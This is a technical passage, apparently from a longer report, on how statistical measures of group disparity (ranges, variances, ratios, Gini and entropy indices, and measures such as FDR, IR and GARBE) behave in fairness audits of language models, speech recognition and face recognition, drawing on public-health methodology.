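Language models add another source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), measured how often this happens in clinical decisions. When they ran an unchanged prompt twice, one model chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure was between 2.5% and 23.7%. If changing a patient's race alters a model's decision no more often than rerunning the same prompt does, race may have had no effect.

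Setting the temperature to zero, as Zhang and colleagues did for ChatGPT, may not remove this variation. The same 2026 audit cites accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs of models configured to give identical answers.

An auditor can measure the effect on the range directly by sending the same neutral prompts as many times as there are real groups and treating each run as a separate "group". The range across runs measures how much disparity the model's randomness creates. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same prompts with five random seeds.

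Repeating prompts reduces only this kind of error. It doesn't make up for testing too few prompts, since a small set may happen to favour some groups. For example, an audit with 20 singers and 100 repetitions each would give precise results for those 20 singers, but not for singers in general.

The variance correction also needs adjusting for such audits. It assumes that sampling errors are independent across groups, but Zhang and colleagues used the same 500 singers for every group. A singer whose recommendations are unstable lowers every group's similarity score, and this shared error does not affect the gaps between groups. If all groups have the same standard error and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ, sampling error adds only (1−ρ) times as much to the variance as it would if the errors were independent. Subtracting the full amount would therefore understate the disparity.

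Recent audits that allow for chance have often found no clear disparity. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. When they planted artificial disparities of known size in the data, their estimates followed those sizes, which makes it less likely that the method was too weak to detect a disparity.

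*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) is less conclusive. It repeated an audit of GPT-4.1 after a year, and none of its nine comparisons showed an individually significant change. The data ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations or more for only five of the nine, and could not rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them.

### Dropping small groups

The simplest way to reduce all these distortions is to leave out groups below a minimum size, but the cut-offs in use are often too low. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, note that some studies of educational software exclude groups of fewer than 10 students. They simulated a classifier that made errors at the same rate for everyone, and compared a group of 10 with 990 other students. In the middle 90% of runs, the gap in false positive rates ranged from 11.5 percentage points in the small group's favour to 18.8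 against it.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 30 to choose a method rather than to exclude groups. If a group and the rest of the population each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, the paper uses a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method that remains valid for small numbers.

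However, no method can reveal much about a very small group. If a model rejects 30% of the population, it must reject at least six people in a group of 10 before the test can detect a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of the population, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the model rejects all of them.

Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who retrains a model to remove a disparity that doesn't exist may make it less accurate for everyone. Choi and colleagues add that a small group can look better served than it is, and that a developer who then adjusts the model in favour of the majority would create a real disadvantage for the minority.

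Dropping groups has drawbacks too, because it leaves out people whom audits are supposed to protect. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out that disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group that is small in a test set may be large in the population. Combining a few attributes can also make nearly every group small. In their example, three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce 2,592 groups.

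They also argue that a fairness measure should not improve just because someone discards data. This objection also applies to weighting gaps by group size. If the range only includes groups of at least 30 people, a company whose worst-served group had 35 people in the test set could remove that group from the range by deleting six of their records. Collecting more data would help, but Choi and colleagues caution that it can expose marginalized people to more surveillance.

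Himmelreich and colleagues suggest keeping every group and deciding in advance whether fairness or unfairness must be proved. Their tests compare each group's accuracy with a minimum standard instead of with other groups' accuracy. The "optimist" considers a model fair unless the data show that some group is below the standard, and the "pessimist" considers it unfair until the data show that every group is above it.

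The choice between the two tests matters most for small groups. If the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 1,000 people, the tests disagree only when the model is right for between 676 and 723 of them. For a group of 20, they disagree when it is right for between 11 and 16.

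## Do ratios, group sizes and group boundaries change the answer?

The comparisons of models A and B so far mostly subtract one accuracy from another, count each group equally and take the five groups as given. An auditor could choose differently on any of these points, and the choice can change which model looks fairer. Public-health researchers faced the same choices earlier, when they tracked whether gaps in illness and death between groups were closing.

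### Subtracting or dividing

The range and the variance are the same whether an auditor measures accuracy or error. Model A's accuracy runs from 82% to 94% and its error rate from 6% to 18%, so the range is 12 points either way. Switching to error reverses the sign of each group's distance from the mean, but squaring removes the sign, so the variance doesn't change either.

Unlike the range, the ratio between the best and worst groups depends on whether it is computed from accuracy or error. Model A's best accuracy is 1.15 times its worst, but its worst error rate is 3 times its best. For model B, the ratios are 1.12 and 2.43, so B is fairer by both. The two ratios can disagree when one model is more accurate overall. Suppose one model is 98% accurate for one group and 94% for the other, and a second model is 90% and 80% accurate. The first is fairer by the accuracy ratio (1.04 against 1.13),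 but the second is fairer by the error ratio (2 against 3).

Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, found that a relative disparity in US mammogram data shrank or grew depending on whether they counted the women who had had a recent mammogram or those who had not. Non-Hispanic white women were 16.6% more likely than Hispanic women to have had one in 1990, and 13.0% more likely in 1998. They were also 13.7% less likely to have gone without one in 1990, and 19.6% less likely in 1998. The simple difference was 7.5 percentage points in 1990 and 7.8 in 1998 by either count.

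Keppel and colleagues recommend always using the adverse event when comparing relative disparities across health indicators. In an audit, that would mean using error rates. The rule makes results comparable, but it isn't evidence that error is a better basis than accuracy.

A measure can also cover both outcomes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) extends the 80% rule, a US guideline on employment discrimination that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. The paper's measure, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates for any outcome. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 10% of another, the approval ratio is 8 and the rejection ratio is 4.5, so the measure uses 8. However, as *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) notes, it depends only on the best- and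 worst-performing groups, so, like the range, it doesn't reflect the groups in between.

Dividing the highest score by the lowest, instead of subtracting, also changes the order of attributes in Zhang and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT's film recommendations. Gender has a larger range of Jaccard scores than religion, but religion has a slightly larger ratio (1.191 against 1.189) because its scores are lower overall. Race also overtakes country, by a similarly small margin.

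### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is a relative measure of spread, equal to the standard deviation divided by the mean. For model A it is 4.3% on accuracy and 32% on error, and for model B it is 5.1% and 37%. Both models have the same mean, so the coefficient ranks them in the same order as the standard deviation does.

The coefficient of variation has no units, so an auditor can use it to compare disparities in quantities measured on different scales. However, the name doesn't always refer to the same formula. *Measures of Health Disparity* gives an 89% rise in the coefficient for regional lung cancer deaths, but it divides the variance by the mean. The mean death rate rose by 70% and the standard deviation by 79%, so the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the mean, gives a rise of only about 5%.

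Absolute and relative measures often diverge when every group's rate changes. Pearcy and Keppel, in *Measuring reduction in disparity among several rates*, give US tuberculosis rates for five racial and ethnic groups. Between 1991 and 2001, the lowest rate fell from 4.1 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 people and the highest from 41.9 to 30.5. The table shows four measures calculated from all five groups' rates.

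| Measure | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 37.8 | 28.8 |
| Standard deviation | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The range and the standard deviation both fell by about a quarter, while both relative measures rose. For these data, the choice between absolute and relative measures matters more than the choice between the range and the standard deviation.

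Ratios and ranges can also disagree in audits of classifiers. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate decision threshold for each group. One model predicted which small agricultural businesses would default on loans. Before the adjustment, it flagged partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations, and afterwards 1.04 times as often, which is close to parity. But the range across all business types more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The model went from flagging about 2% of each type to between 16% and 19%, and a gap of a few points is small relative to rates that high. The two measures also disagree partly because the ratio compares only two types of business, while the range covers all of them.

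In Narla's consumer-lending test, the ratio between the lowest and highest income groups fell from 2.78 to 0.97 because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The range fell only slightly, from 2.4 to 1.8 points, so neither measure reflected how much worse the model now treated everyone.

### Is the choice a value judgement?

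Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, argue that choosing between a difference and a ratio is partly a moral decision. Their example is prostate cancer in the United States, where death rates fell for both Black and white men between 1990 and 2005. The gap narrowed from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. They also imagine the rates falling further, to 2.2 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would still be slightly above its 1990 level, even though very few men in either group would be dying of the disease.

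They conclude that someone who relies only on the ratio implicitly treats equality as all that matters, regardless of how many people die. The difference reflects the number of deaths more closely, but it doesn't record the overall level either, as model C's range of zero shows.

*Race and Mortality Revisited* disputes that the choice is about values. In its example, two groups take a test, and lowering the pass mark might raise their pass rates from 80% and 63% to 95% and 87%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, although nobody's ability has changed. The ratio of pass rates falls, while the ratio of failure rates rises. On this view, a useful measure should stay constant when only the pass mark moves, and neither differences nor ratios do.

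The objection applies directly to classifiers, because changing the score at which a model approves a loan is like moving a pass mark. It is a good reason not to treat either measure as showing how differently a model scores two groups. The objection is weaker when the concern is how many people a model rejects, since a smaller gap in rejections is then a real improvement.

The practical advice in public health is to report both. The CDC, the US public-health agency, states in its current guide that there is no gold standard and that the literature recommends both absolute and relative measures. *Choosing a Suite of Health Disparity Indicators*, from the National Cancer Institute report by Sam Harper and John Lynch, agrees but gives priority to absolute disparity, because public-health efforts often depend on the number of people affected. For groups with no natural order, such as racial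 groups, it recommends the between-group variance as the absolute measure and two entropy measures, the Theil index and the mean log deviation, as the relative ones:

$$\text{Theil index} = \sum_k p_k r_k \ln r_k \qquad \text{mean log deviation} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{1}{r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the group's share of the population and $r_k$ is its rate divided by the overall average rate. Both measures are zero when every group has the average rate. Like other relative measures, they depend on whether the auditor uses accuracy or error. Model A's Theil index is 0.077 on error but only 0.0008 on accuracy. Model B's values are lower, at 0.059 and 0.0006.

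### Rates near zero

Relative measures become unreliable when rates are very low, a familiar problem in biometrics. If a system fails for 0.1% of one group and 0.4% of another, the ratio is 4, although the gap is only three failures per thousand attempts. If the best-served group has no failures, the ratio is undefined. This can easily happen by chance in a small group. If the true error rate is 5%, a test on 20 people has a 36% chance of finding no errors.

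The mean log deviation is also undefined if any group has a rate of zero. The Theil index and the coefficient of variation can still be calculated, but when all the rates are low, tiny differences between groups make both measures large.

### Choosing the reference point

Relative measures need a denominator, and distance-based measures need a reference point. Pearcy and Keppel use the index of disparity, which is the average distance of the group rates from a reference rate, as a percentage of that rate. For tuberculosis, the index rose by 46% when they used the lowest group rate as the reference, but by only 12% when they used the mean of the group rates.

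The choice of measure or reference rate can determine whether disparity appears to rise or fall. In an example from Harper and colleagues, four groups have smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the third group's rate then rises to 40%. The index of disparity rises by 11% if the reference is the best group's rate but falls by 7% if it is the average. The range stays at 40 points, and the standard deviation rises slightly, from 14.8 to 15.0. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.46 to 0.43, even though one group is worse off and no group is better off.

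Harper and colleagues also see a value judgement in measuring from the average, because it means accepting a fall in inequality that comes from making some groups worse off. They suggest that health researchers may have inherited this reference point from economists, for whom it makes more sense because money can be moved from rich people to poor people and health cannot. Accuracy is more like health in this respect.

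### Equal groups or equal persons

The variance can count larger groups for more. If $p_k$ is a group's share of users, the size-weighted variance is:

$$\text{weighted variance} = \sum_k p_k(y_k-\mu)^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_k p_k y_k$$

Model A has the smaller variance when every group counts equally (14.4 against 20), but B has the smaller variance when groups are weighted by their share of users (10.3 against 12.5). Much of this reversal comes from the two largest groups, which contain 80% of the users. B serves them equally well, while A has a six-point gap between them. The weighted variance can be written as a sum over pairs of groups, with each squared gap multiplied by both groups' shares. This gap therefore accounts for 35% of A's weighted variance, compared with 10% of its unweighted variance.

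Harper and colleagues compare counting groups equally to the US Senate, where each state has the same number of votes, and weighting groups by size to the House of Representatives, where each person has roughly equal weight. The case for counting groups equally is that, if equality between racial groups is already a goal, a disadvantage shouldn't matter less because the group is small. The case for weighting is that groups matter because of the people in them. If counties count equally, each of the 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County.

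Weighting groups by size can hide severe treatment of a minority. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a positive result to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. They criticise a measure called subgroup fairness, which multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by its share of the population. The measure is 14.7 points if the minority makes up 30% of the population, but only 0.7 if it makes up 1%. The size-weighted standard deviation falls less steeply, from 32 points to 7. The range is 70 points in both cases.

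Rates for small groups are uncertain, so a measure that gives those groups less weight is more likely to hold up on new data. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a utilitarian might accept worse results for a small group in return for better results for a large one. They consider subgroup fairness a valid measure, but not one that protects minorities.

The National Cancer Institute report weights groups by size because its focus is the total burden of disease. *Discounting Health Grades for Disparity*, which graded the health of Wisconsin's population, used the size-weighted variance for similar reasons. An audit that estimates how many users a model fails has a similar purpose. An audit that checks whether the model works for each language community has a stronger reason to count groups equally.

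Keppel and colleagues warn against mixing equal weighting of groups with weighting by size. They compared racial and ethnic disparities in early prenatal care in Maine and Mississippi, using the average distance of the groups from a reference rate. Mississippi had the larger disparity whether they counted groups equally throughout or weighted them by size throughout. But when they measured each group's distance from the statewide rate, which is a weighted average, and then averaged those distances equally, Maine had the larger disparity, at 7.7 points against 5.7. In Maine, 95% of births were to non-Hispanic white women, so the statewide rate was close to their rate and far from those of the other groups.

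The CDC guide nevertheless includes an index of this mixed kind, along with a population-weighted one, and notes that the choice of whether to weight involves equity considerations. Auditors can produce the same mixture by comparing each group's accuracy with that of the whole test set and then taking an unweighted average of the gaps. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) asks researchers to state whether they used scores, gaps or ratios, how they combined them, and why.

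These choices don't always affect the conclusion. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition*, which covered 59 countries, tried 12 combinations of measures, including absolute and relative changes, weighted and unweighted measures, and comparisons of all groups or only the extremes. For each health outcome, the 12 combinations gave very similar results.

### Merging and splitting groups

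Suppose the company combines groups 2, 3 and 4 because it considers them too small to report separately. The merged group's accuracy is 88% under model A and about 90.1% under model B.

| Measure | A, five groups | A, merged | B, five groups | B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance, groups equal | 14.4 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| Variance, weighted by size | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |

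The unweighted variance now ranks B as fairer instead of A, although both models treat every user exactly as before.

Merging can never raise the range, because the merged group's accuracy is an average of the accuracies that went into it. It must lie between the highest and the lowest of them, so it can't extend the extremes. The size-weighted variance can't rise either, because it splits exactly into two parts:

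$$\text{variance before merging} = \text{variance after merging} + P \times \text{variance inside the merged group}$$

Here $P$ is the merged group's share of users, and the last variance, also weighted by size, is the variance between the original groups that were merged. Merging discards that last term, which is never negative. For model B, the three merged groups have accuracies of 93%, 88% and 83%, with a weighted variance of 13.3. Together they contain 35% of users, so merging them removes 4.6 from the total variance. For model A, the three accuracies are equal, so merging removes nothing.

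This exact split is one of the main reasons *Choosing a Suite of Health Disparity Indicators* recommends the between-group variance and the entropy measures. Researchers can use it to see, for example, whether disparities by education are growing within racial groups while disparities between those groups are shrinking.

The unweighted variance has no such protection, because merging groups gives each remaining group more weight. Under model A, groups 1 and 5 are two of the five groups before the merger and two of the three afterwards. Their distances from the mean stay the same, but they count for more in the average squared distance.

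A company could game the unweighted variance by splitting groups. If it divided model A's group 2 into ten groups that all had 88% accuracy, the unweighted variance would fall from 14.4 to 5.1, apart from any added sampling error. The range and the weighted variance would not change.

The guarantees apply to rates such as accuracy. For a false positive rate, the weights must be each group's share of the truly negative cases, not its share of all users. For AUC, even the guarantee about the range fails, because the AUC of a merged group also depends on how the model ranks people from one original group against people from another.

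Splitting groups further never lowers the range or the weighted variance, and it can raise them. If every user were a separate group, the range would be 100 percentage points for any model that is right for some users and wrong for others. Neither measure determines how finely to divide people, so auditors need to justify their categories on other grounds.

Broad demographic categories can hide disparities among the smaller groups within them. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested medical risk scores on 26 detailed racial groups, using records of 418,000 emergency visits. US health records often combine such groups, for instance by listing Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". According to Medical Xpress (2023), the differences within a broad category were often larger than those between broad categories.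 Some extra spread is expected among smaller groups because their estimates have more sampling error.

Finer divisions can also reverse a trend. Harper and colleagues used the mean log deviation to measure inequality in US life expectancy. Between 1969–1973 and 1999–2003, inequality rose by 9.5% across states but fell by 10.4% across counties. They argue that statistics alone can't settle which unit to use. States make sense for deciding how to distribute federal money by state, while counties may better reflect differences in race and income.

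*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) suggests choosing the aspect of race that matters most for the AI system in question. Audits of facial analysis, for example, have focused on physical appearance instead of self-reported identity.

Keppel and colleagues connect the choice of boundaries to the choice of weights. Few people would object if a researcher widened an income band from 200–300% of the poverty threshold to 200–400%. Weighting by group size partly compensates when boundaries are this arbitrary, and the same reasoning applies to age bands in an audit. It is less persuasive for religions or languages, which exist independently of how an auditor groups people.

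Very small groups can change whether an attempt to make a model fairer seems to have worked. Narla applied the threshold-setting tool to models trained on the COMPAS data, using six racial groups. For one model, the range in positive predictions appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points. But the test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those two groups, the range fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

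## What have side-by-side comparisons on real systems found?

Several research teams have calculated more than one summary measure for the same speech, face-recognition or social-media data. In the speech studies, the range and the standard deviation rank most models in the same order. Switching from differences to ratios, or from one base metric to another, changes the results much more.

### The range and the standard deviation on speech systems

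*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) tested five Dutch speech-recognition models on native children, native teenagers, older native speakers, non-native teenagers and non-native adults. Three share a design called a conformer. The first was trained on recordings of native adults, the second also on faster and slower copies of those recordings, and the third on all of these plus copies with altered sound spectra. The other two are OpenAI's small Whisper model before and after extra training on the Dutch recordings.

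The table gives results for read speech. The figures are calculated from the published word error rates, using K−1 as the divisor, as Patel and colleagues do.

| Model | Average word error rate | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, original | 42.4% | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Conformer | 40.0% | 35.7 | 15.3 |
| Whisper, extra training | 42.0% | 38.4 | 17.1 |
| Conformer, changed speed | 38.6% | 38.6 | 16.6 |
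| Conformer, changed speed and spectra | 37.2% | 39.1 | 16.3 |

Standard deviation ranks the three models with the largest ranges in the opposite order, mostly because of their error rates for non-native teenagers. After extra training, Whisper's error rate for these teenagers is 57.7%, close to the 60.8% for non-native adults, its worst-served group. The last conformer's rate for the teenagers is 49.6%, almost eight points lower than its rate for non-native adults. For recordings of people talking to a machine instead of reading aloud, both measures rank all five models in the same order.

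The altered recordings lowered the average error rate but increased the disparity. In the talking-to-a-machine test, every group did better with the last conformer than with the first, yet the range rose from 20.8 to 28.0 and the standard deviation from 9.6 to 11.2. Native teenagers, who already had the lowest error rate, improved the most.

Patel and colleagues report ten standard deviations, of which seven match the values recalculated from their group error rates. The other three are all for Whisper. For the original Whisper on read speech, they report 15.6 instead of 13.6, which makes its error rates look less even across groups than those of the first conformer. They note that Whisper's standard deviation does not fully agree with its low scores on their other bias measures, and suggest that this is because the measures use different reference points. For read speech, the recalculated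 figure removes the conflict.

The reference point does matter in the talking-to-a-machine test. One measure averages the gaps between the five groups and native adults in telephone conversations. The original Whisper scores only 1.6 points, against 21 to 26 for the other four models, although it has the largest range and standard deviation of the five. It looks fair because it also transcribes the native adults' conversations badly, with an error rate of 54%.

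Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, ran a similar test on speaker verification systems, which check whether two recordings come from the same person. A false match occurs when the system accepts recordings of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two recordings of one person. They measured both error rates for five systems on speakers of nine nationalities.

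For each type of error, the range and the standard deviation order one of the ten pairs of the five systems differently. For false non-matches, ECAPA has a range of 6.11 points and a standard deviation of 1.92, while ResNetSE34V2 has a larger range (6.34) but a smaller standard deviation (1.76). With only eight speakers per nationality, a different set of speakers could easily have changed this order.

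Together, the two studies allow 40 comparisons between models, and range and variance rank the models differently in five of them. In all five, the two models' ranges are within 5% of each other, although reversals are possible at gaps of up to 55% for five groups and about 110% for nine.

### Three measures for face recognition

Researchers have proposed measures that combine a face-recognition system's disparities in false matches and false non-matches. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) compared three of these measures in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), from the Swiss institute Idiap, uses ranges. The Inequity Rate (IR), from the US standards institute NIST, uses ratios of the highest rate to the lowest. The Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), which Howard and colleagues proposed themselves,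 uses the gaps between all pairs of groups.

If FMR is the false match rate, FNMR is the false non-match rate and α is the weight on false matches, the formulas are:

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \left[\alpha\,\text{range(FMR)} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{range(FNMR)}\right]$$

$$\text{IR} = \left(\frac{\max \text{FMR}}{\min \text{FMR}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\max \text{FNMR}}{\min \text{FNMR}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

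$$\text{GARBE} = \alpha\,G_{\text{FMR}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{FNMR}}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{mean pairwise gap}}{2 \times \text{mean rate}}$$

G is a version of the Gini index, adjusted for small numbers of groups. A perfectly even system scores 1 on FDR, 1 on IR and 0 on GARBE. Unfairness lowers FDR and raises the other two.

Howard and colleagues applied the measures to 126 algorithms that NIST had tested on US police photographs of eight groups, divided by race and gender. With equal weights, more than 95% of the FDR scores fell between 0.9 and 1. IR ranged from 2.4 to 26.4, and GARBE from 0.165 to 0.618.

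FDR scores cluster near 1 because the error rates are low, and false matches barely affect them. For one algorithm, false non-match rates ranged across groups from 1.29% to 6.54%, and false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%. Its FDR is about 0.974, and false matches account for less than 1% of the shortfall from 1, even though the highest false match rate is 50 times the lowest. IR uses that ratio and the corresponding ratio of 5 for false non-matches, and comes to about 16. Howard and colleagues found that false matches typically contributed as much as false non-matches to FDR only when α was about 0.99.

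The measures were judged on three criteria. Both kinds of error should contribute in an intuitive way under normal weights, the scale should have recognisable reference points, and the measure should still work if a group has no errors. FDR fails the first. IR fails the other two, because it has no upper limit and involves dividing by zero when a group has no errors. GARBE meets all three.

These criteria test whether a score is easy to read and calculate, not whether it ranks systems correctly. For example, FDR scores are hard to interpret because they bunch near 1, but the bunching does not change their order. The same team wrote the criteria and designed the measure that passed them.

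Howard and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can lower GARBE by merging groups. In their example, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, and G is 0.25. Combining the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each, so G falls to zero. The example uses error counts, whereas GARBE uses error rates. If the groups were equal in size and had error rates of 5%, 5% and 10%, merging the first two would raise G to 0.33. Merging the second and third would lower it to 0.20, so the concern is still valid.

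### Groups between the extremes

Real systems have no agreed answer to check a fairness measure against. Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024), in *Sum of Group Error Differences*, therefore simulated verification systems with four groups and known disadvantages. In a system labelled 1:1:2:5, the third group has twice the false match rate of the first two, and the fourth has five times their rate. These ratios apply at the threshold where the system accepts 95% of genuine pairs from each group.

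The next table shows what happens when the third group's disadvantage grows from 2 to 3.

| Measure | 1:1:2:5 | 1:1:3:5 |
|---|---|---|
| IR | 13.62 | 13.62 |
| FDR | 0.9923 | 0.9923 |
| GARBE | 0.0793 | 0.0905 |
| Standard deviation of equal error rates | 0.00433 | 0.00374 |

IR and FDR stay the same because they measure only the extremes. Elobaid and colleagues therefore call them unusable when some groups fall between the best and the worst. That is too strong, because an auditor who wants to measure the worst gap can still use them.

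The fall in the standard deviation is more surprising. Elobaid and colleagues attribute it to less variation among the groups, but the designed false match rates vary slightly more in the second system. The standard deviation is 1.64 for the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 5, and 1.66 for 1, 1, 3 and 5. The figure in the table, however, is based on the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The simulation did not control that rate, so the fall is not evidence against the standard deviation itself.

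In another comparison by Elobaid and colleagues, GARBE and the standard deviation are both lower for a 1:5:5:5 system than for a 1:5:5:2 system. They consider this a failure because the fourth group is worse off in the first system. Whether it is one depends on values, because the first system also treats three of the four groups equally, which is some reason for a measure of differences between groups to be lower.

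Their own measure, the Sum of Group Error Differences, takes the relative distances of each group's false match rate and false non-match rate from the system's overall rates, and adds the two. The auditor then reports the average and standard deviation of these sums. Lin and colleagues' speech survey uses the same name for a different measure, the plain sum of pairwise gaps.

The average rises from 1.15 to 1.32 in the example above, as Elobaid and colleagues intended. But it is still 0.24 for a system that treats all four groups equally. The overall rate includes comparisons between people from different groups, whom the system can tell apart more easily, so every group's rate is worse than the overall rate. The average therefore reflects both the disparity between groups and the difficulty of telling apart people within a group.

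### When the least accurate system looks fairest

Chouchane and colleagues calculated FDR, IR and GARBE for their five speaker-verification systems and reached the same conclusion on the three criteria as Howard and colleagues. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they could calculate IR for only one system, because the others each had no false matches for at least one nationality. Across all the settings they tried, they could calculate only 8.6% of IR values.

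They also published each nationality's error rates at the threshold where the two overall error rates are equal, so other measures can be compared. The table shows false non-match rates, and the standard deviation is calculated with K as the divisor.

| System | Average rate | Range | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average | Highest ÷ lowest | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERes2Net | 1.21% | 2.72 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.51 |
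| CAM++ | 1.37% | 4.12 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 30 | 0.61 |
| ECAPA | 1.79% | 6.11 | 1.92 | 1.07 | 28 | 0.59 |
| ResNetSE34V2 | 1.89% | 6.34 | 1.76 | 0.93 | undefined | 0.52 |
| ResNetSE34L | 3.00% | 8.02 | 2.15 | 0.72 | 90 | 0.41 |

ResNetSE34L is the least fair system by range, standard deviation and ratio of extremes, but the fairest by G and by the standard deviation divided by the average. Its mean pairwise gap is 2.5 points, twice that of ERes2Net. Its G is still lower because G has the average error rate in its denominator, and ResNetSE34L's average is two and a half times that of ERes2Net.

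Auditors often switch from the range to the standard deviation and divide by the average at the same time. For these systems, the switch alone reverses the order of one pair out of ten, while dividing the standard deviation by the average reverses five. The choice between an absolute and a relative measure affects the ranking of these systems far more than whether the measure includes the groups between the highest and lowest.

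Including false matches does not change the result for ResNetSE34L. With equal weights on the two kinds of error, it is the least fair of the five by FDR (0.937) and the fairest by GARBE (0.37). Chouchane and colleagues found that it had the lowest GARBE at every threshold they tested, and they describe a trade-off in which fairness improves as accuracy falls. At least part of that trade-off comes from the GARBE formula, because adding the same number of percentage points to every group's error rate would lower GARBE while leaving the gaps between groups unchanged.

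Howard and colleagues offer system designers a choice among the face-recognition algorithms with the best combinations of accuracy and GARBE. One has a false non-match rate of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, and another has 0.38% and 0.37. Designers who treat this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness also need to know the absolute gaps between groups, which may not be smaller for the second algorithm.

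### What NIST publishes

The tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, list each face-recognition algorithm's best and worst group error rates alongside five measures of disparity. The groups for false matches are the 50 combinations of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, while those for false non-matches are based only on region of birth.

Three of the five measures are ratios of the worst group's rate to the best group's rate, to the arithmetic mean of all groups' rates, and to their geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product of K rates. The fourth is the average distance of the groups' rates from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, and the fifth is the Gini coefficient.

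The order of the company's models A and B changes from one column to the next. Error rates are 6%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 18% for A, and 7%, 7%, 12%, 17% and 17% for B.

| Measure on error rates | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | 3.00 | 2.43 | B |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.50 | 1.42 | B |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.59 | 1.53 | B |
| Average log distance | 0.11 | 0.16 | A |
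| Gini coefficient (G above) | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |

The three measures with the worst group's rate in the numerator agree with the range, and the two that average over all groups agree with the standard deviation. All five are relative measures and both models have the same average error, so the disagreement here comes only from how much weight each measure gives the middle groups.

In 2022, NIST preferred to measure disparity as the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a draft in which NIST added two criteria to the three from Howard and colleagues and found no measure ideal on all five. One concern was that, when error rates are very low, an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another could look worse than an algorithm that makes more errors for both.

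The geometric mean reduces this problem but does not remove it. If model A's error rate for group 1 fell from 6% to 0.1%, the ratio of worst to best would jump from 3 to 180, and the ratio of worst to geometric mean would rise from 1.59 to 3.60, even though no group was worse off. If group 1 had no errors, the geometric mean would be zero and the ratio to it would be undefined.

Dividing the worst group's error rate by the arithmetic mean avoids division by zero unless every group has no errors. However, with K groups this ratio can't exceed K, because the worst group is part of the mean. This caps the measure at 50 for 50 groups and compresses large disparities. With the geometric mean, the 2022 results for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, while nearly all those for false non-matches were between 1 and 2.

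The disparity an auditor finds can depend heavily on which groups and errors they compare. In the same year, the vendor Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups, which Biometric Update reported as a claim to leadership in reducing bias. In NIST's wider comparison, the algorithm scored 1.01 for false non-matches, which is almost perfect parity, but 20.63 for false matches, meaning that the worst-served group had a false match rate about 20 times the geometric mean.

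### The international standard

Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, reported that the drafters of an international standard had settled on two measures for more than two groups: the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, and a Gini-based measure. The drafters no longer recommended aggregate measures, and had not decided what to do when a group has no errors.

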